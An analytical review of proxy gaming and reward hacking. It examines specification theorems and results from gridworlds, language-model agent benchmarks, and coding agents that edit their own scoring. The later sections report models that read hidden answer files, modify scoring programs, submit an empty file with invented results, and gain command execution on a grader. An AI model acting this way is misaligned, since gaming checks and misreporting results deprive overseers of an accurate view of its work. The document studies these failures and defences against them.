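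The proof is correct, but nearly all of the conclusion comes from the assumption about g. In the linear chain from parameters to outcomes, g is Mᵀ(c − aw). The coding agent's 12 goal features limit the rank of M, so g lies in a space of at most 12 dimensions and can't be isotropic among 10 billion parameters. With the same σ, the expected gain would be nearly 29,000 times smaller than the theorem's. A real language model handles many kinds of problem, so 12 is probably far too low, but the relevant number is still the number of ways outcomes can change. Zhang and colleagues similarly note, in a remark on their proof, that the result depends on the dimension of the unconstrained subspace and not directly on the total number of shared parameters.

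The available measurements also suggest that the changes made in training are not isotropic. If the changes to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix were isotropic noise, the leading direction would account for only about 0.1% of their total squared size. Yet Deng and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning the leading direction captures a large part of the improvement in performance, and training just thirteen well-placed parameters can achieve much of the same improvement. This evidence is indirect because it concerns changes that build up over a whole training run, while the theorem is about one small step.

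Even where the gain grows like √d, gaming does not necessarily become more attractive relative to honest work. With k identical controls, like the production lines in the factory on the river, a step of length 1 has √k times the effect it has with one control. The theorem predicts this growth, but the effects on the goal and the proxy grow equally, so the trade-off stays the same. The quantity g·Δ can also be positive when there is nothing to game. If the proxy is identical to the goal and a is 0.5, half of every honest improvement counts as gaming.

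The conclusion about sharing parameters also depends on assuming that gaming steps leave the judging and repairing roles unaffected. But the judging role learns to predict whether the solver will succeed, and the repairing role is rewarded when it does. An easier version of the problem is enough for the solver to succeed, so a change to the shared parameters could benefit all three roles and still be gaming.

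The paper's experiments don't settle this question. Zhang and colleagues trained three separate models of 7 billion parameters each, but these solved none of the test problems, so there were no successes to check for gaming. A single model that only wrote translations also solved none. The complete system reduced gaming, with 6.4% of its solver-approved translations changing the meaning of the problem, compared with 35.7% after training on the solver's verdict alone. Removing the judging role raised the figure to 33.3%, which suggests that the extra judgment accounted for most of the reduction.

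TinyLoRA would allow a more direct test. Experimenters could train the same frozen model on the same faulty proxy with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 adjustable parameters, and compare the true reward at the same proxy scores. If the true reward were lower with more adjustable parameters, their number would matter in itself, not only because it helps a system score higher on the proxy.

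## How open the environment is

Two coding agents with the same number of parameters can work in different environments. One may solve practice problems on a sealed computer, while the other runs a power company's software. People who call the second agent's situation high-dimensional often mean that its environment is open, but "open" can mean three different things.

An environment may have many possible outcomes. A shuffled pack of cards can end up in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, but anyone who knows the rules of a card game can work out in advance what each order is worth. An environment may also contain outcomes that the designer didn't foresee, and a single one can be enough for an agent to game the proxy. If the proxy for a cleaning robot is the amount of visible dust, the robot can game it even in a two-room flat by sweeping the dust under a rug. Finally, the agent may be able to affect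 the scoring process. A heating system could reach its thermostat's target temperature by warming the sensor instead of the room.

Attainability, the stand-in for openness introduced at the start, depends on the range of outcomes and the designer's uncertainty about the world, not on whether the agent can reach the scoring process.

### How much a designer must specify

In their paper on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe proxy must contain more information when attainability is low. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

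In their model, Marklund and colleagues call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines, although much worse results may be possible. The upper baseline is the best average result a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the environment or the goal. The lower baseline is the average result when a capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without that information. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would do all it could to force the world into some arbitrary arrangement, which would probably be a catastrophe.

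Their theorem states that if the average result reaches the threshold, then

information about the goal in the proxy ≥ (1/α) · D,

where α is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D is a KL divergence, this time between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability t, the safety threshold. The other lands heads with probability b, the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the reward there. D is the average evidence, in bits, that a toss of the first coin gives against the hypothesis that it is the second:

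D = t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, this is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. The table shows the resulting bound (own calculation).

| Attainability | Least information in a safe proxy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7 bits |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes) |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (290 megabytes) |

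A person who says which of two responses is better provides at most one bit of information, so a designer who relied only on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them at an attainability of one in a million. But the amounts of information required are not prohibitive in themselves. Many photographs take up more than 290 kilobytes, and language models train on far more than 290 megabytes of text, much of it about what people want.

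Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of outcomes, because any one of them is so unlikely to be attainable. But D depends on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to write it out. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, and the designer and the agent share a numbered list, a number of about seven bits will usually be enough to identify a safe outcome, however long its full record is. Picking one out would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be rare among raw records, most of which are gibberish, but one short rule could exclude the gibberish. The theorem does not account for such a rule.

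### Why the information adds up

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a toy case. Each outcome is randomly and independently made either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. The outcomes are also randomly split into 1/α groups, and only one group, chosen at random, is attainable. The agent then picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

The designer is like a travel agent who must recommend a restaurant in each of a million cities before a client flies to one of them, chosen at random. If one restaurant in a hundred is good, blind recommendations will be right 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per city. Knowing about the restaurants in one city doesn't help with any other, so the travel agent needs at least 2.33 million bits in total. Concentrating on a few cities doesn't reduce the total, because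 the information needed for a city rises faster and faster as the success rate there increases.

### When outcomes resemble one another

The sum depends on each outcome's reward being independent of all the others. If every good restaurant displayed a certificate, "choose a certified restaurant" would work in all million cities.

The household thermostat, with its attainability of 0.95, shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose its log also records 20 coin tosses that nobody can influence. Any particular log then has an attainability below one in a million, and the bound rises from about 2.5 bits to about 2.6 million bits. But the tosses don't affect anyone's comfort, so the task is no harder to specify.

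A second version of the theorem deals with this by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound then uses the attainability of a cell, which is the chance that a capable agent can bring about at least one outcome in it. If one cell contains every log in which the house is warm, its attainability is 0.95, and the bound is again 2.5 bits.

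Marklund and colleagues doubt that this kind of generalisation helps the designer in practice. They assume that the environment has no randomness and that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no more attainable than a single outcome in it. The coin tosses violate the assumption about similar outcomes, because exactly one of the 1,048,576 versions of a warm house is attainable.

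The size of the bound depends heavily on which pattern is more realistic. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. A cell of a thousand outcomes then has an attainability of about 0.001, which lowers the bound from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. A cell of a million outcomes has an attainability of 63%, and the bound is 3.7 bits. "The power grid runs for a year without a blackout" describes a huge number of possible records, and in most circumstances some of them will be attainable. The bound is large only if good outcomes come in many unrelated kinds and each kind is rarely attainable. This may be true of very ambitious projects, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

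The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes is unrelated to which outcomes are good. This is doubtful, because people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves.

### Objectives that can change, and agents that stop early

The proxy in the theorem scores only results. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist and contrast them with objectives that score the actions themselves, such as rewarding an AI system for imitating what people do. In the toy case, most policies may be safe even if very few outcomes are, just as almost any random signal to the robot's joints leaves it on the floor. An objective that scores actions could therefore specify ordinary behaviour with little information. But it would lack the main attraction of consequentialist objectives, which is that a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

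The proxy is also fixed in advance. A travel agent who could wait for the client to call from the airport would need information about one city instead of a million, and the bound would fall to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should keep learning what the designer wants from feedback, questions and observation of the world. They leave open whether this would prevent catastrophe. Both this approach and the regular checks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose would work only if people could correct the agent in time.

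Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. They start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, then multiply each policy's probability by e^(λf), where f is its expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer may convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better average result than the upper baseline. This requires only that some of the uninformed policies are sometimes better than others.

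The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the goal plus independent noise, where η is a small positive number. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward at first rises at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the uninformed policies, so the gain may be tiny. The theorem doesn't show where to stop raising λ. It also shows only that a helpful proxy exists. The one a designer builds may not be helpful, because real errors are often related to the goal, unlike the noise in the proof.

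### Gaming on very small grids

Proxy gaming doesn't require an open environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of simple environments, none larger than 10 by 10 cells. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers want.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a version of a boat race in which the track is a 3 by 3 square with its centre blocked, leaving eight cells. The goal is to go round the track. Four of the cells contain arrows. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point for each step.

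A lap takes eight steps and earns 12 − 8 = 4. Moving back and forth between a corner and the next arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps, which is also 4 in eight steps. Both strategies earn the same reward at every step, alternating between +2 and −1, so the proxy reward doesn't distinguish between them. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both agents moved back and forth.

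If an outcome is the full record of a 100-step race, this track has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible outcomes. But nothing in the race is random or unknown, so a capable agent could bring about any of them with certainty. Attainability is 1, and the bound is as low as it can be. A low bound doesn't prevent gaming, because it is only the minimum information a safe proxy needs, and a proxy can contain that much and still reward the wrong thing.

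Another of their environments is a tomato-watering grid like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, with a bucket in place of the sprinkler. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The proxy is the number of plants that look watered to the agent. When the agent puts the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered, so the proxy stays at its maximum while the plants dry out. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. The agent can affect the scoring process in this environment, although the environment is small and the designers knew about the bucket.

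Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same environments to language models as text, with races of 50 steps. The prompts didn't mention the goal or the reward.

| Environment | Model | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Boat race | Qwen2.5-14B, after training on the proxy | about 22 | about 0 |
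| Tomatoes | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomatoes | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being asked to and earned close to the highest possible true reward. Qwen2.5-14B earned nearly the same proxy reward by going back and forth. The track was equally closed for both, so openness can't explain the difference.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the dithering to a failure of exploration. The trained models never tried a lap, so training couldn't reinforce one. In other environments, they tried prompts encouraging exploration and finer-grained credit for individual steps, but neither solved the problem. Exploration couldn't have been enough in the boat race, because a model that discovered laps would have earned no more for them than for dithering.

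The harm in these environments is small, since the worst a boat can do is go round the wrong way. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. The openness of an environment may therefore affect how bad proxy gaming can get more than whether it happens.

### Exploits that are harder to reach

Openness could protect a proxy if loopholes are harder to find in a larger environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this by placing games inside a simulated file system that contained planted exploits. The software records whether a model uses one, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions.

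The experimenters hid the answer to a Wordle puzzle at six levels of difficulty. At level 0 the instructions told the model where the answer file was. At level 1 the file was in the home folder among decoys, and at levels 2 and 3 it was one and two folders deeper. Level 4 added more folders and decoys, and level 5 also encrypted the answer and put the key in a separate folder. Five models played 30 times at each level.

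Models used the exploit less as it became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5 read the answer in all 30 runs at level 0 and in none of the 150 runs at higher levels. The drop after level 0 is hard to interpret, because a model might reasonably take directions to a file as permission to open it. The other three models showed a decline at later levels, which is better evidence that the effort of finding an exploit affects how often models use it.

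The experiment added places to look but kept the number of exploits at one. A real environment may gain exploits as it grows, in which case they wouldn't necessarily become harder to find. Whether the agent finds one depends on how common they are and how far it searches, as with the loopholes among a language model's outputs.

How often models used an exploit also depended heavily on its kind. In a wider test of 12 models on 21 games, models read a hidden solution in 13% of runs on average and exploited a bug in the game's code in 35%. One such bug, in Wordle, filled in any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, models read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5% of runs but inserted text into them in only 4%. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs, so a model's use of one exploit doesn't reliably predict its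 use of another.

Explicitly forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour reduced the models' cheating but didn't stop it. The software may also have counted some curiosity as cheating, because the standard prompts gave the models access to the files without forbidding them to read any.

### Agents that change their own tests

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent reduces them by loosening the safety limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. In their model, the simulator is one more part of the outcome. If the agent can write its own score, every goal feature is effectively omitted from the proxy. In practice, the simulator should be treated separately, because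 a designer may be able to put the scoring process out of the agent's reach without restricting anything else the agent does.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often this happens in machine learning work. Their agents had to improve a model that predicted credit risk, recognised images or classified the sentiment of sentences. The scoring program was in the same folder as the code the agents were editing. The experimenters protected the scoring program by running a clean copy outside the folder, and the test data by blocking access to it during training. They tried each protection with scripted attacks and with ordinary agents told simply to improve the score.

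| Protection | Scripted change to the scoring succeeds | Scripted reading of test data succeeds | Ordinary runs with a false score or leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring program | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting the scoring program was enough against the ordinary agents because they never tried to read the test data. This protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. The scripted attacks show that it wouldn't be enough against an agent that looked for other routes.

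The 50% figure should be interpreted with some caution. It was the same for both language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, and half of the runs used one agent design and half another, so one design may have changed the scoring program every time and the other never. Both models are also small, and a weak model might edit the program out of confusion. But when the program could be edited, the reported scores were often well above the true ones, so the edits did have the effect of proxy gaming.

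More capable models also interfere with their scores. In Thaman's benchmark, tampering was the most common type of shortcut for OpenAI's o3. When asked to speed up code, one model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. Other models exploited gaps in the checks without altering them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results. Protecting the scoring files and checking the format of answers more strictly reduced shortcuts by 41.5%, and limiting access to files reduced them by 36.9%. The much larger reduction reported earlier required combining both measures with randomised intermediate outputs and verification of each step.

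Moving the scoring process to another machine does not always protect it from the agent. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to find lasting repairs for faults, reports that in an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw in the environment and gained the ability to run its own commands on the grading system.
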